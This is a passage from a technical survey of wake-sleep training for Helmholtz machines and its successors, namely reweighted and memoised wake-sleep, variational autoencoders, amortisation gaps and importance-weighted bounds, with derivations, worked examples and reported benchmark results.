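1. In the wake phase, the inference network samples hidden states for a real data point. The generative weights then change so that each layer's state becomes more probable given the layer above.
2. In the sleep phase, the generative model samples hidden states and a data point of its own, which the inventors called a fantasy. The inference weights then change so that the hidden states behind the fantasy become more probable given the layer below.

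Let $p_j$ be the probability that the generative model gives to unit $j$ being on, and $q_k$ the probability that the inference network gives to unit $k$. With a learning rate $\epsilon$, the updates for a generative weight $w_{kj}$ (downwards from $k$ to $j$) and an inference weight $v_{jk}$ (upwards from $j$ to $k$) are

$$\text{wake:}\quad \Delta w_{kj}=\epsilon\,s_k\,(s_j-p_j),\qquad\qquad \text{sleep:}\quad \Delta v_{jk}=\epsilon\,s_j\,(s_k-q_k).$$

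Suppose unit $j$ is on during the wake phase, although its probability of being on was only 0.3 under the generative model. With $\epsilon=0.1$, every weight to $j$ from an active unit above rises by 0.07, and weights from inactive units don't change.

Each rule uses only the states of the two connected units and a probability computed at one of them. In backpropagation, the standard way to train deep networks, the update for one weight also depends on weights further along the path to the output, and it is unclear how a synapse in a brain could access those. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (Bredenberg and Savin, 2023) therefore treats wake-sleep as a candidate explanation of how sensory cortex learns. In its version, top-down and bottom-up inputs arrive on different branches of the same neuron, and a gating signal determines which of them drives it.

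### Two phases, two objectives

Write $p_\theta(x,z)$ for the generative model with weights $\theta$, and $q_\phi(z\mid x)$ for the inference network with weights $\phi$. For each real data point $x$, the wake phase takes a step to lower

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log q_\phi(z\mid x)-\log p_\theta(x,z)\big]=-\log p_\theta(x)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big),$$

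which is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed. Only $\log p_\theta(x,z)$ depends on $\theta$, so a single sample of $z$ from the inference network gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. $F$ falls if the model gives the data a higher probability, or if the model's posterior moves closer to the inference network's output. Variational inference usually holds the posterior fixed and improves the approximation, whereas the wake phase holds the approximation fixed and changes the posterior.

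"The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks" derives $F$ as the number of bits needed to send $x$ to someone who has the generative model, by first sending a hidden state and then whatever that state leaves unexplained. If two hidden states would each take 4 bits in total, the sender can use the choice between them to send one bit of another message, which reduces the net length to 3 bits. Spreading probability over several good explanations therefore reduces the net length, which is shortest when the sender picks each hidden state with its posterior probability.

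The inference weights could in principle follow the gradient of $F$ too, but estimates of that gradient get noisier as the network grows. The sleep phase avoids the problem by lowering a different quantity, the forward KL averaged over the model's own fantasies:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(z\mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(z\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This amounts to training on the log score with simulated pairs, except that the simulator itself keeps changing.

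A sleep step that lowers $S$ can raise $F$. In the example of the alarm with two possible causes, moving a factorised network from its best reverse-KL fit to its best forward-KL fit reduces $S$ but makes $F$ infinite. Wake-sleep therefore does not descend a single objective. Bredenberg and Savin express the two objectives as KL divergences in opposite directions between the same two joint distributions. The wake phase lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,q_\phi\,\|\,p_\theta)$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the distribution of the real data, and the sleep phase lowers $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,\hat p\,q_\phi)$.

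If some setting of the weights makes the two joint distributions equal, both divergences are zero there and nearly equal close to it. For example, if two coins have probabilities of heads of 0.5 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.51 nats in one direction and 0.37 in the other, but for 0.5 and 0.51 it is 0.0002 nats in both directions. The conflict between the phases therefore matters mainly early in training, or when no setting makes the distributions equal.

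### Results and weaknesses in 1995

The inventors first tried the algorithm on 4 × 4 images, each generated by randomly choosing vertical or horizontal bars and then randomly choosing which of those bars to draw. After 2 million examples, the learned distribution was 0.10 bits from the true one, and the reverse KL between the inference network and the model's posterior was 0.08 bits. The weights to the pixels had to be kept positive to get an interpretable solution. Without this constraint, the algorithm still found the correct distribution, but with a much more complicated set of hidden causes.

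They then trained ten networks on 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits, one network per digit, with 700 examples of each. They assigned each new image to the digit whose network could describe it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.7% for copying the label of the most similar training image and at least 5.6% for a network trained on the labels by backpropagation. A code based only on how often each pixel is on needed 59.0 bits per image. The ten networks needed 33.8 bits, including 3.3 to identify the network, and a single larger network trained on all the digits needed 37.3.

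The inventors described two weaknesses. First, the sleep phase trains the inference network on fantasies, although the network's job is to interpret real data, and the two look quite different early in training. Second, the network treats the units within a layer as independent given the layer below, so it can't represent explaining away, such as the dependence between the alarm's two causes once it has sounded.

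They did not consider the second weakness fatal, because the wake phase also changes the model. If two models give the data the same probability, $F$ is lower for the one whose posterior is closer to the inference network's output. The wake phase therefore moves towards models with nearly factorial posteriors, and it seems to have found one on the bars problem, given the 0.08 bits.

In the alarm example, this adaptation can remove both causes from the model. Suppose training starts from the true model, each phase runs to convergence, and the wake phase can change the probability of each cause and of the alarm given the causes. After the first sleep phase, the factorised network infers "neither cause" for 22% of alarms. The next wake phase fits the model to these inferences, so the alarm now sounds 5% of the time when neither cause is present. The predicted rate of alarms rises from the correct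 19% to 23%. Over further cycles, the probability of each cause shrinks towards zero and the rate at which the alarm sounds on its own approaches 19%. In this limit, the model again predicts the data perfectly and the inference network is exact, but neither cause ever occurs in the model.

### When the algorithm converges

Nobody had proved convergence even for a linear Helmholtz machine until Ikeda, Amari and Nakahara, in *Convergence of The Wake-Sleep Algorithm*, analysed one in 1998. Their example is factor analysis, in which one hidden number $y$ affects several measurements $x$ at once:

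$$x=y\,g+\text{noise},\quad y\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad\text{with the inference network}\qquad y=r^{\top}x+\delta,\quad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2).$$

The vector $g$ states how strongly $y$ affects each measurement, and the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The inference network gives the exact posterior when

$$r=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}g}{1+g^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}g},\qquad s^2=\frac{1}{1+g^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}g}.$$

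For two measurements with $g=(1,1)$ and a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean is a third of the sum of the measurements, and the posterior variance is 1/3.

Expectation-maximisation (EM), the standard method for models with hidden variables, also alternates between two steps. Both steps lower the same reverse KL, so the probability of the data never falls. The wake phase follows the gradient of one of these steps, but the sleep phase lowers the forward KL, so wake-sleep's resemblance to EM doesn't prove that it converges.

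Ikeda and colleagues looked for a quantity that falls throughout training and did not find one. They instead followed the average updates in continuous time and found that changes in $s^2$ can raise the reverse KL, but changes in $g$, $\Sigma$ and $r$ never do. In the example with two measurements, while $r$ is still zero, the network explains none of the variation in $y$, so the sleep phase moves $s^2$ towards the full variance, 1. The reverse KL is lowest at $s^2=1/3$, so if $s^2$ is 0.5, the sleep phase increases it and the reverse KL rises. But $r$ approaches its exact value whatever the value of $s^2$, and once it gets there, both divergences are lowest at the same $s^2$. The algorithm therefore converges to the maximum-likelihood solution, although the reverse KL may rise on the way.

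The proof relies on the exact posterior being realisable, meaning that some setting of the inference weights represents it exactly. Both divergences are zero at that setting, so it doesn't matter which one the sleep phase minimises. This also suggests a safer version of the algorithm, in which each sleep phase runs until the inference network has converged. The sleep phase then does the same job as EM's first step, and the combined procedure is a known generalisation of EM that shares its guarantee of convergence.

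Practitioners usually take one sleep step at a time and give up that guarantee. In *Natural Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, Várady, Volpi and colleagues (2020) compared the two schedules and found that longer sleep phases reduce the number of iterations but increase the total time.

Ikeda and colleagues showed that wake-sleep can miss the maximum-likelihood solution without realisability. They changed the inference network's mean from $r^{\top}x$ to $f(r^{\top}x)$, where $f$ is nonlinear. The exact posterior mean is still linear in $x$, so the network's mean is wrong for most data. The reverse KL is lowest when $s^2$ equals the exact posterior variance, however wrong the mean is, whereas the forward KL is lowest when $s^2$ equals that variance plus the average squared error of the mean. The best $r$ also differs between the two. The wake phase then fits the generative model to values of $y$ that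 are too widely scattered, and more training does not correct this.

### Reweighted wake-sleep

In the wake phase, the generative model learns from a single guess at the hidden state, even if that guess explains the data badly. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, draw $K$ guesses and weight them by how well they explain the data:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde\omega_k\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x,z_k),\qquad \tilde\omega_k=\frac{\omega_k}{\sum_{l}\omega_l},\qquad \omega_k=\frac{p_\theta(x,z_k)}{q_\phi(z_k\mid x)}.$$

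These are importance sampling weights, with the inference network as the proposal distribution. If $K=1$, the only weight is 1 whatever the guess was, so the update is the same as in ordinary wake-sleep. Bornschein and Bengio therefore interpret wake-sleep as following a biased estimate of the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x)$. The bias comes from dividing by the sum of the weights, which is a noisy estimate. The bias vanishes as $K$ grows, as long as the inference network gives positive probability to every hidden state that is possible under the posterior. In the alarm example, "neither" gets a weight of zero, so it does harm only if all the guesses are "neither", which has a 22% chance of happening with one guess and 0.06% with five.

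The same weights can train the inference network. Replacing $\log p_\theta(x,z_k)$ with $\log q_\phi(z_k\mid x)$ gives a "wake-phase" update that lowers the forward KL on real data instead of fantasies, although it too is biased for finite $K$. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a three-layer model with $K=5$ reached an average log-likelihood of −171.4 nats with no updates to the inference network, −93.4 with only sleep-phase updates, −92.8 with only wake-phase updates and −91.9 with both.

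Bornschein and Bengio also tried a more flexible inference network, which can represent explaining away because each unit can depend on units already sampled in the same layer. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on MNIST in nats (lower is better) for models with 200 units per hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Wake-sleep | Reweighted, factorised layers | Reweighted, dependent units |
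|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116.3 | 103.1 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 106.9 | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| 3 | 101.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 |

Reweighting helps at every depth. Letting units depend on one another gains 8.1 nats with one hidden layer but only 1.2 with three. Using more guesses per data point brought no significant gain beyond about 5 with the flexible networks and about 25 with the factorised ones.

Le, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow*, asked when each way of training the inference network is better. Sleep-phase updates are biased because fantasies differ from real data, and wake-phase updates are biased because $K$ is finite. Neither bias should change the ideal end point, where the model matches the data and the inference network matches the model's posterior. At that point, fantasies are distributed like real data, and all the weights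 are equal, so normalising them introduces no error.

Away from the end point, whether sleep-phase or wake-phase updates work better depends on the model. One test used a grammar that generates sentences such as "astronomers saw stars with telescopes", with the parse tree as the hidden state. Few of the guessed trees produced exactly the observed sentence, so the weighted estimates were very poor and sleep-phase updates worked better. In another test, on images with up to two digits, Le and colleagues used wake-phase updates, and the results kept improving as $K$ grew.

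A third test used 20 overlapping clusters of points, and the initial model gave the later clusters very low probabilities. After training with $K=2$ and sleep-phase updates, the model gave no probability to ten of the 20. The inference network was accurate for this reduced model, so it never proposed the missing clusters, and the generative model could not relearn them. Wake-phase updates also lost clusters when there were few guesses. With 20 guesses they recovered every cluster, but sleep-phase updates still failed. Le and colleagues fixed this by drawing a fifth of the guesses uniformly from all the clusters, which worked even with $K=2$.

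Le and colleagues cite a result that the number of guesses needed for an accurate estimate grows roughly as $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q))$. An inference network that is 10 nats from the posterior would need around 22,000 guesses per data point. Increasing $K$ can therefore correct a fairly good inference network, but correcting a bad one takes too much computation.

### Memoised wake-sleep

The inventors' reply to the problem of factorial posteriors relies on the model being able to change what its hidden units mean. Hewitt, Le and Tenenbaum (2020), in *Learning to learn generative programs with Memoised Wake-Sleep*, consider models that cannot do this because their hidden state is a short program in a fixed language. For example, the program might be a regular expression (a pattern that describes a set of strings) inferred from five strings such as email addresses. Usually only a few programs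 explain the data well, and the inference network may need thousands of guesses to find one. Ordinary and reweighted wake-sleep discard the programs they find after each step and repeat the search the next time they process the same data point.

Memoised wake-sleep stores them. For each training example $x_i$, it keeps a memory of the $M$ best programs found so far and repeats these steps:

1. The inference network proposes some new programs for $x_i$.
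2. The algorithm ranks the old and new programs by $p_\theta(z,x_i)$ and keeps the best $M$.
3. It draws one program from the memory with probability proportional to $p_\theta(z,x_i)$.
4. It trains both the generative model and the inference network on that program.

The distribution $Q_i$ used in step 3 is the exact posterior restricted to the stored programs and rescaled. Its reverse KL from the full posterior is therefore

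$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)=-\log\sum_{z\in\text{memory}}p_\theta(z\mid x_i).$$

If the stored programs hold 90% of the posterior probability, the error is 0.11 nats. For a given model, every replacement in step 2 increases this share and so reduces the error. Updating the memory, unlike the sleep phase, therefore lowers the same $F$ as training the generative model.

Hewitt and colleagues give convergence results for three cases. They assume that the inference network is flexible enough and that its probability of proposing each of the $M$ most probable programs never drops towards zero.

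- If the model is fixed and the memory can hold every program, the inference network converges to the exact posterior.
- If the model is fixed and the memory is finite, the memory and the inference network both converge to the best approximation with $M$ programs.
- If the model is learned, the model and the memories converge to a local optimum of the evidence lower bound, and the inference network learns to match the memories.

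The last result is stronger than any known for ordinary or reweighted wake-sleep, where such optima are fixed points but training may not reach them. But the guarantee comes from the memories, which exist only for training examples, so inference for a new data point depends on the inference network or a fresh search.

In experiments, the memory saved a lot of computation. On 1,500 sets of strings, memoised wake-sleep reached a negative log-likelihood of 84.1 nats with two evaluations of the model per step, while the reweighted algorithm reached 85.0 with ten. Another test used images generated by simple rules with 2% random noise, where a wrongly inferred rule makes the data look noisier than they are. With two evaluations per step, the memoised algorithm's error in the learned noise level was 0.01, compared with 0.74 for the reweighted one.

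These gains depend on the posterior being concentrated on a few programs. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by grouping points into clusters and varying how much the clusters overlapped. With little overlap and two evaluations per step, the memory reduced the KL divergence by about 10 nats compared with the better of two other methods, but with heavy overlap the reduction was only 0.07 nats.

### A recent use: epidemics and wildfires

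Migliorini and Smyth (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Coupled Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time*, use the two phases to fit models of many interacting parts, such as people who infect one another. In one test, an epidemic spread through a network of 32 nodes and was observed in ten snapshots, each showing about half of the nodes. The sleep phase simulates epidemics and snapshots from the current model. It uses these to train a neural network to estimate how probable the later snapshots are, given the current state of every node. In the wake phase, this neural network guides a sequential Monte Carlo sampler, which simulates many possible histories at once and drops those that fit the snapshots badly. The wake phase then adjusts the infection and recovery rates to make the surviving histories more probable.

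After training on 50 epidemics, the method estimated the four rates with relative errors that added up to 0.33 on average. The total was 0.67 for the best earlier method and 9.46 for a sampler without a learned guide. The results varied a lot between runs, so the advantage over the earlier method is less certain than the advantage over the unguided sampler.

Migliorini and Smyth also trained the guide with a loss that estimates density ratios. On the epidemic, this loss did about as well (0.36). On satellite data of real wildfires, the forward KL was clearly better at reconstructing which areas were burning (cross-entropy of 0.88 versus 1.99), though the test set had only 26 week-long sequences.

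### Which limits hold

In wake-sleep, enough sleep-phase training makes the inference network exact if the generative model converges and the network can represent that model's posterior. If the network cannot represent the posterior, it approaches the best forward-KL fit, and the generative model may never reach the maximum-likelihood solution. Drawing more samples per data point in reweighted wake-sleep removes the bias from the generative model's updates, but a factorised inference network still cannot represent posterior dependencies between latent variables.

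Inference that is exact for the learned model can also be wrong about the process that produced the data. The alarm model that lost its causes predicts every alarm rate correctly and its inference network is exact, but it can't be used to decide whether cause B is present. The same risk exists whenever different hidden causes can produce the same data. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict or compress the data. Someone who wants to know the actual causes has to restrict the model in advance, as the inventors did with positive weights and Hewitt and colleagues do with a fixed programming language.

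None of these inference networks has a query limit when used alone, but Le and colleagues note that a network gains one when used as a proposal for importance sampling. As for the data limit, a Helmholtz machine takes inputs of a fixed size, so additional data arrive as separate queries. The additional data can improve the generative model, but no result here shows that the error of each answer shrinks as data accumulate.

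## Amortised variational inference: one network and one lower bound

Wake-sleep trains its inference network on simulated data because estimates of the gradient of the evidence lower bound (ELBO) were too noisy to train it on the ELBO directly. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) and *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra, 2014) independently introduced a much less noisy estimate for continuous hidden variables. Their method trains the inference network and the generative model together on the ELBO. This removes wake-sleep's conflict between two objectives, but errors in the inference network still distort the generative model.

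### The bound and its shortfall

Bayes' rule gives $p(x)=p(x,z)/p(z\mid x)$ for every hidden state $z$ that is possible given $x$. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting $\log q(z\mid x)$, and averaging over draws of $z$ from the approximation $q$ gives

$$\log p(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x,z)-\log q(z\mid x)\big]}_{\text{ELBO}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log q(z\mid x)-\log p(z\mid x)\big]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}.$$

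The second term is the reverse KL, which is never negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound on the log probability of the data and falls short by exactly the reverse KL. When the alarm with two possible causes sounds, $\log p(x)$ is $\log 0.19=-1.66$. The factorised fit with the lowest reverse KL treats cause A as certain and gives B a probability of 0.1. Its ELBO is $\log 0.1=-2.30$, and the difference is the 0.64 nats found earlier.

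If the generative model is fixed, $\log p(x)$ is a constant, so every increase in the ELBO reduces the reverse KL by the same amount. If the generative model is learned too, the ELBO can also rise because the model gives the data a higher probability, and the ELBO alone doesn't show which has happened.

### Training a variational autoencoder

A rearranged form of the ELBO is more convenient for training:

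$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when hidden states sampled from $q_\phi$ make the data probable. The second term penalises $q_\phi$ for differing from the prior.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the prior is usually a standard normal distribution. A neural network called the decoder turns a hidden state into a distribution over data. The inference network, also called the encoder, outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each hidden variable. One training step works as follows:

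1. Take a batch of data points and run the inference network on each to get $\mu$ and $\sigma$.
2. Draw noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and set $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$.
3. Run the decoder on $z$ and compute $\log p_\theta(x\mid z)$.
4. Subtract the KL divergence from the prior, which has the closed form $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$.
5. Backpropagate through both networks and change all the weights in the direction that raises the result.

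For example, if the inference network outputs $\mu=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.5$ for a single hidden variable and the noise is $-0.4$, then $z$ is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.64 nats. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per data point was enough with batches of 100.

Step 2 is the reparameterisation trick. The inference weights affect $z$ only through the distribution that it comes from, and one can't differentiate a random draw directly. The older estimator avoids this by using only the value of the function $f$ whose average it differentiates. Reparameterisation moves the randomness into $\epsilon$, which doesn't depend on the weights, and so can use the slope of $f$ as well:

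$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}[f(z)]=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[f(z)\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(z)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla_\phi f(\mu_\phi+\sigma_\phi\epsilon)\big].$$

Suppose $z$ is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and $f(z)=z^2$. The gradient of the expected value of $f(z)$ with respect to the mean is 6. Both estimators are right on average, but an estimate from one draw has a standard deviation of about 15 with the older method and 2 with reparameterisation.

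The trick requires $z$ to change smoothly with the weights. The alarm's causes are either present or absent, so a small change in a weight either leaves a draw unchanged or flips it. Kingma and Welling therefore list as an advantage of wake-sleep that it also works with discrete hidden variables.

### How this differs from wake-sleep

A VAE updates its decoder in essentially the same way as wake-sleep's wake phase. It trains its inference network on real data to lower the reverse KL, whereas wake-sleep trains its own on fantasies to lower the forward KL. Both of the VAE's networks therefore maximise the same lower bound.

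Kingma and Welling compared the VAE with wake-sleep on images of handwritten digits and of a face, using the same inference network for both. VAE training converged considerably faster and reached a higher ELBO for every number of hidden variables they tried. This measure somewhat favours the VAE, because VAE training maximises the ELBO, while the sleep phase minimises a different objective.

A single objective also makes convergence easier to analyse. In *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, Rohleff and Schropp (2026) analysed models of how individual patients respond to drugs. They proved that ELBO training converges to the set of stationary points of the ELBO, where its gradient is zero, even if the inference network is never fully trained between model updates. Such a point need not maximise the ELBO, and in general it is not the maximum-likelihood solution.

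In exchange, VAE training loses the forward KL's tendency to cover every explanation. The inference network may also generalise badly because it learns only from the real data. Rezende and colleagues found that without added noise during training, their inference network was inaccurate on data it had not seen.

### The approximation gap and the amortisation gap

The shortfall of a trained VAE has two sources. The chosen family of distributions may not contain the exact posterior, and the inference network may not pick the best member of the family. Let $q^*_x$ be the member with the lowest reverse KL for the data point $x$. Then

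$$\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*_x\,\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q^*_x\,\|\,p)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}.$$

The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the inference network as a compressed version of a table with one entry per data point. The amortisation gap is the loss from this compression.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured both gaps. They found $q^*_x$ by optimising the approximation separately for each of 1,000 training images (100 for the dataset with the largest images) instead of using the inference network's output. To estimate $\log p(x)$, they used the higher of two lower bounds, one of which moves samples from the prior to the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions. Checks on simulated data suggested this estimate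 was accurate to about 0.1 nats on the two simpler datasets and 1 nat on the third.

The table gives the gaps in nats for two families of distributions. In the first, the hidden variables are independent and normally distributed. The second is more flexible because it passes normal draws through additional trained transformations.

| Training images | Normal: approximation gap | Normal: amortisation gap | Flexible: approximation gap | Flexible: amortisation gap |
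|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced to 3 bits per pixel | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the harder datasets, most of the error came from the inference network rather than the variational family. The separate optimisation may have stopped short of the optimum, in which case the amortisation gaps were larger than measured. But the networks were small, with 200 units per hidden layer on the first two datasets. Widening the inference network's hidden layers to 500 units reduced the amortisation gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on Fashion-MNIST.

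These gains were on training images. On new images of clothing, the approximation gap stayed about the same, but the inference network overfitted more than the decoder. A larger inference network gave clearly worse answers on these images than a smaller one with a flexible family, although the two generative models were about equally good.

Later work still treats the amortisation gap as a serious problem. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports that even a powerful inference network usually gives suboptimal answers in practice, and *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) says this gap is often the dominant one. Whether it can be closed at all depends on the generative model.

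### When one network can match separate optimisation

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, asked when a network that takes one data point at a time as input can match factorised variational inference, which optimises a separate distribution for each data point. Let $\nu_n^*$ be the best parameters for the distribution over the hidden state behind observation $x_n$. To match factorised inference, the network must compute a function $f$ with $f(x_n)=\nu_n^*$ for every $n$. No such function exists if two identical observations have different best parameters.

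They proved that a suitable function always exists for simple hierarchical models, which have the form

$$p(x_{1:N},z_{1:N},\theta)=p(\theta)\prod_{n}p(x_n\mid\theta,z_n)\,p(z_n\mid\theta).$$

Here, as in VAEs, each observation has its own hidden state, and the observations are connected only through the shared unknowns $\theta$. Conversely, a model structure must have this form if it allows such a function for every choice of its probability distributions.

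One of their examples is $x_n=\theta+\tau z_n+\text{noise}$, with a standard normal prior on $z_n$ and a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. The best mean for $z_n$ is

$$\frac{\tau}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(x_n-\bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of all the observations. If $\tau=\sigma=1$ and the average is 2, an observation of 4 has a best mean of 1. The rest of the dataset affects this answer, but only through an average that is the same for every observation. The network can store it as a constant, so a slope, an intercept and one variance are enough for a dataset of any size. With 10,000 observations, the network matched separate optimisation in about a tenth of the time.

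A hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state depends on the previous one, does not meet the condition. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be ill or well on day 1, stays in the same state overnight with probability 0.9, and on each of three days takes a test that is right 80% of the time. The probability that the patient is ill on day 2 is 97% if all three tests are positive, but 33% if only the day 2 test is positive. The best factorised approximation also depends on the neighbouring tests, so a network whose only input is the day's own result cannot produce it.

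Giving the network the neighbouring results would solve the problem in a three-day sequence, but in a longer one more distant results also matter. Margossian and Blei proved that for some hidden Markov models, no function of only part of the data can close the gap, however large the network. A network that takes in the whole dataset can close it, but then amortisation no longer saves anything over separate optimisation.

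For VAEs, this means that the gaps Cremer and colleagues measured on training images are not inherent in the models. In Margossian and Blei's own test on 10,000 images of clothing, hidden layers of 64 units were wide enough to match separate optimisation. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that training finds it. In a smaller nonlinear example, runs from some random starting points had not converged after 20,000 iterations. The result also concerns the training data, and the network matches the best factorised approximation, not the exact posterior.

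### Richer families

Normalising flows reduce the approximation gap. They start from a simple distribution $q_0$ and pass its draws through invertible functions. If these functions turn $z_0$ into $z_T$, the new density satisfies

$$\log q_T(z_T)=\log q_0(z_0)-\log\lvert\det J\rvert,\qquad J=\frac{\partial z_T}{\partial z_0}.$$

The determinant measures how much the functions stretch space. In one dimension, for example, doubling every length halves the density. A common design keeps the determinant easy to compute by splitting the hidden variables into two groups, then scaling and shifting one group by amounts that depend on the other. This also makes the two groups dependent, which the factorised normal family doesn't allow.

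In the 2018 measurements on CIFAR-10, the flexible family had a smaller approximation gap than the normal one (1.60 nats compared with 14.75) but a larger amortisation gap (42.12 nats compared with 37.47). *The Diffusion Encoder*, which uses another rich family, notes that the inference network must also be able to adapt its output to each data point.

Flows can help with that too, because their trained functions add capacity to the inference network. Cremer and colleagues tested this by fixing a trained decoder, so that the exact posteriors stayed the same, and training new inference networks with no hidden layers. Switching from factorised normal distributions to flows lowered the approximation gap from 1.91 to 0.43 nats and the amortisation gap from 43.22 to 12.86 nats. Some improvements that researchers had credited to more flexible posteriors may therefore have come from better amortisation.

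### Refining the answer for each data point

Semi-amortised inference uses the network's answer as the starting point of a separate optimisation. If $\lambda_0$ is the set of parameters that the network outputs for $x$, each refinement step is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\alpha\,\nabla_\lambda\,\mathrm{ELBO}(\lambda_t,x).$$

*Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* also uses these steps in training and backpropagates through them, so the network learns to output good starting points instead of good final answers. Iterative amortised inference is a related method in which a trained network computes each update from the current parameters and their gradient.

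Refinement also gives a rough test of a single answer. Margossian and Blei suggest running a few steps of separate optimisation after training and checking whether the ELBO rises. If it does, the inference network has probably left an amortisation gap. If it doesn't, the answer may still be poor, because some problems need many steps before any improvement appears.

Refinement adds computation to every query, which amortisation was meant to avoid. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) instead adapts the inference network's own parameters to each input. But all these methods search within the same variational family, which limits how much error they can remove. On CIFAR-10, perfect refinement would have removed 37.47 of the 52.22 nats of error, leaving 14.75.

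### Tighter bounds and a weaker training signal

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, kept the VAE's two networks but changed the bound. They draw $K$ hidden states for each data point and average their importance weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal L_K(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K\sim q_\phi(z\mid x)}\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\right],\qquad w_k=\frac{p_\theta(x,z_k)}{q_\phi(z_k\mid x)}.$$

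With $K=1$ this is the ELBO. The bound never gets looser as $K$ grows, and it approaches $\log p(x)$ if the weights are bounded. Suppose an inference network for the alarm gives equal probability to "A alone", "B alone" and "both". The bound is −2.04 with $K=1$ and −1.81 with $K=2$, and approaches the exact $\log p(x)$ of −1.66 as $K$ grows.

The reverse-KL fit that treats A as certain fails the condition on the weights, because it never proposes "B alone" and the weight of that state would be infinite. Every state it does propose has a weight of 0.1, so the bound stays at −2.30 however many draws one takes.

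On MNIST, a model with one layer of hidden variables reached a negative log-likelihood of 84.8 nats when trained with $K=50$ draws. A VAE that used its 50 draws only to average the ordinary ELBO reached 86.4. The decoder's update is the same as in reweighted wake-sleep, but here the inference network also follows the gradient of the bound that trains the decoder.

Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, showed that a larger $K$ can make the inference network worse. As $K$ grows, the bound approaches $\log p(x)$, which doesn't depend on the inference network at all. The average gradient for the inference weights therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, while the random noise in its estimate shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. Dividing signal by noise gives

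$$\mathrm{SNR}(\phi)\propto\frac{1/K}{1/\sqrt K}=\frac{1}{\sqrt K},\qquad \mathrm{SNR}(\theta)\propto\frac{1}{1/\sqrt K}=\sqrt K.$$

The decoder's ratio improves because its average gradient approaches the gradient of $\log p(x)$, which is usually not zero. For large $K$, multiplying the number of draws by 100 makes the decoder's ratio ten times larger and the inference network's ten times smaller. In a test on a simple normal model, the inference network's ratio followed this rule from $K=1$ onwards, while the decoder's fell before it rose.

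Rainforth and colleagues then trained networks on MNIST with 64 draws per image. One version trained both the decoder and the inference network on a single 64-draw bound. Another trained the decoder on that bound but the inference network on the average of four 16-draw bounds. The second version scored better on the 64-draw bound (−85.68 compared with −86.11), even though its inference network was trained on a looser bound. The two generative models were about equally good.

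Better gradient estimators have since solved much of this problem. Tucker, Lawson and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly Reparameterized Gradient Estimators for Monte Carlo Objectives*, applied the reparameterisation trick a second time, to a term that the ordinary estimator handles noisily. The new estimate is still unbiased, and its signal-to-noise ratio for the inference network grows like $\sqrt K$, as *On Signal-to-Noise Ratio Issues in Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) notes. *Learning with Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (2024) confirmed the advantage with an asymptotic analysis. But this solution again needs hidden variables that can be reparameterised.

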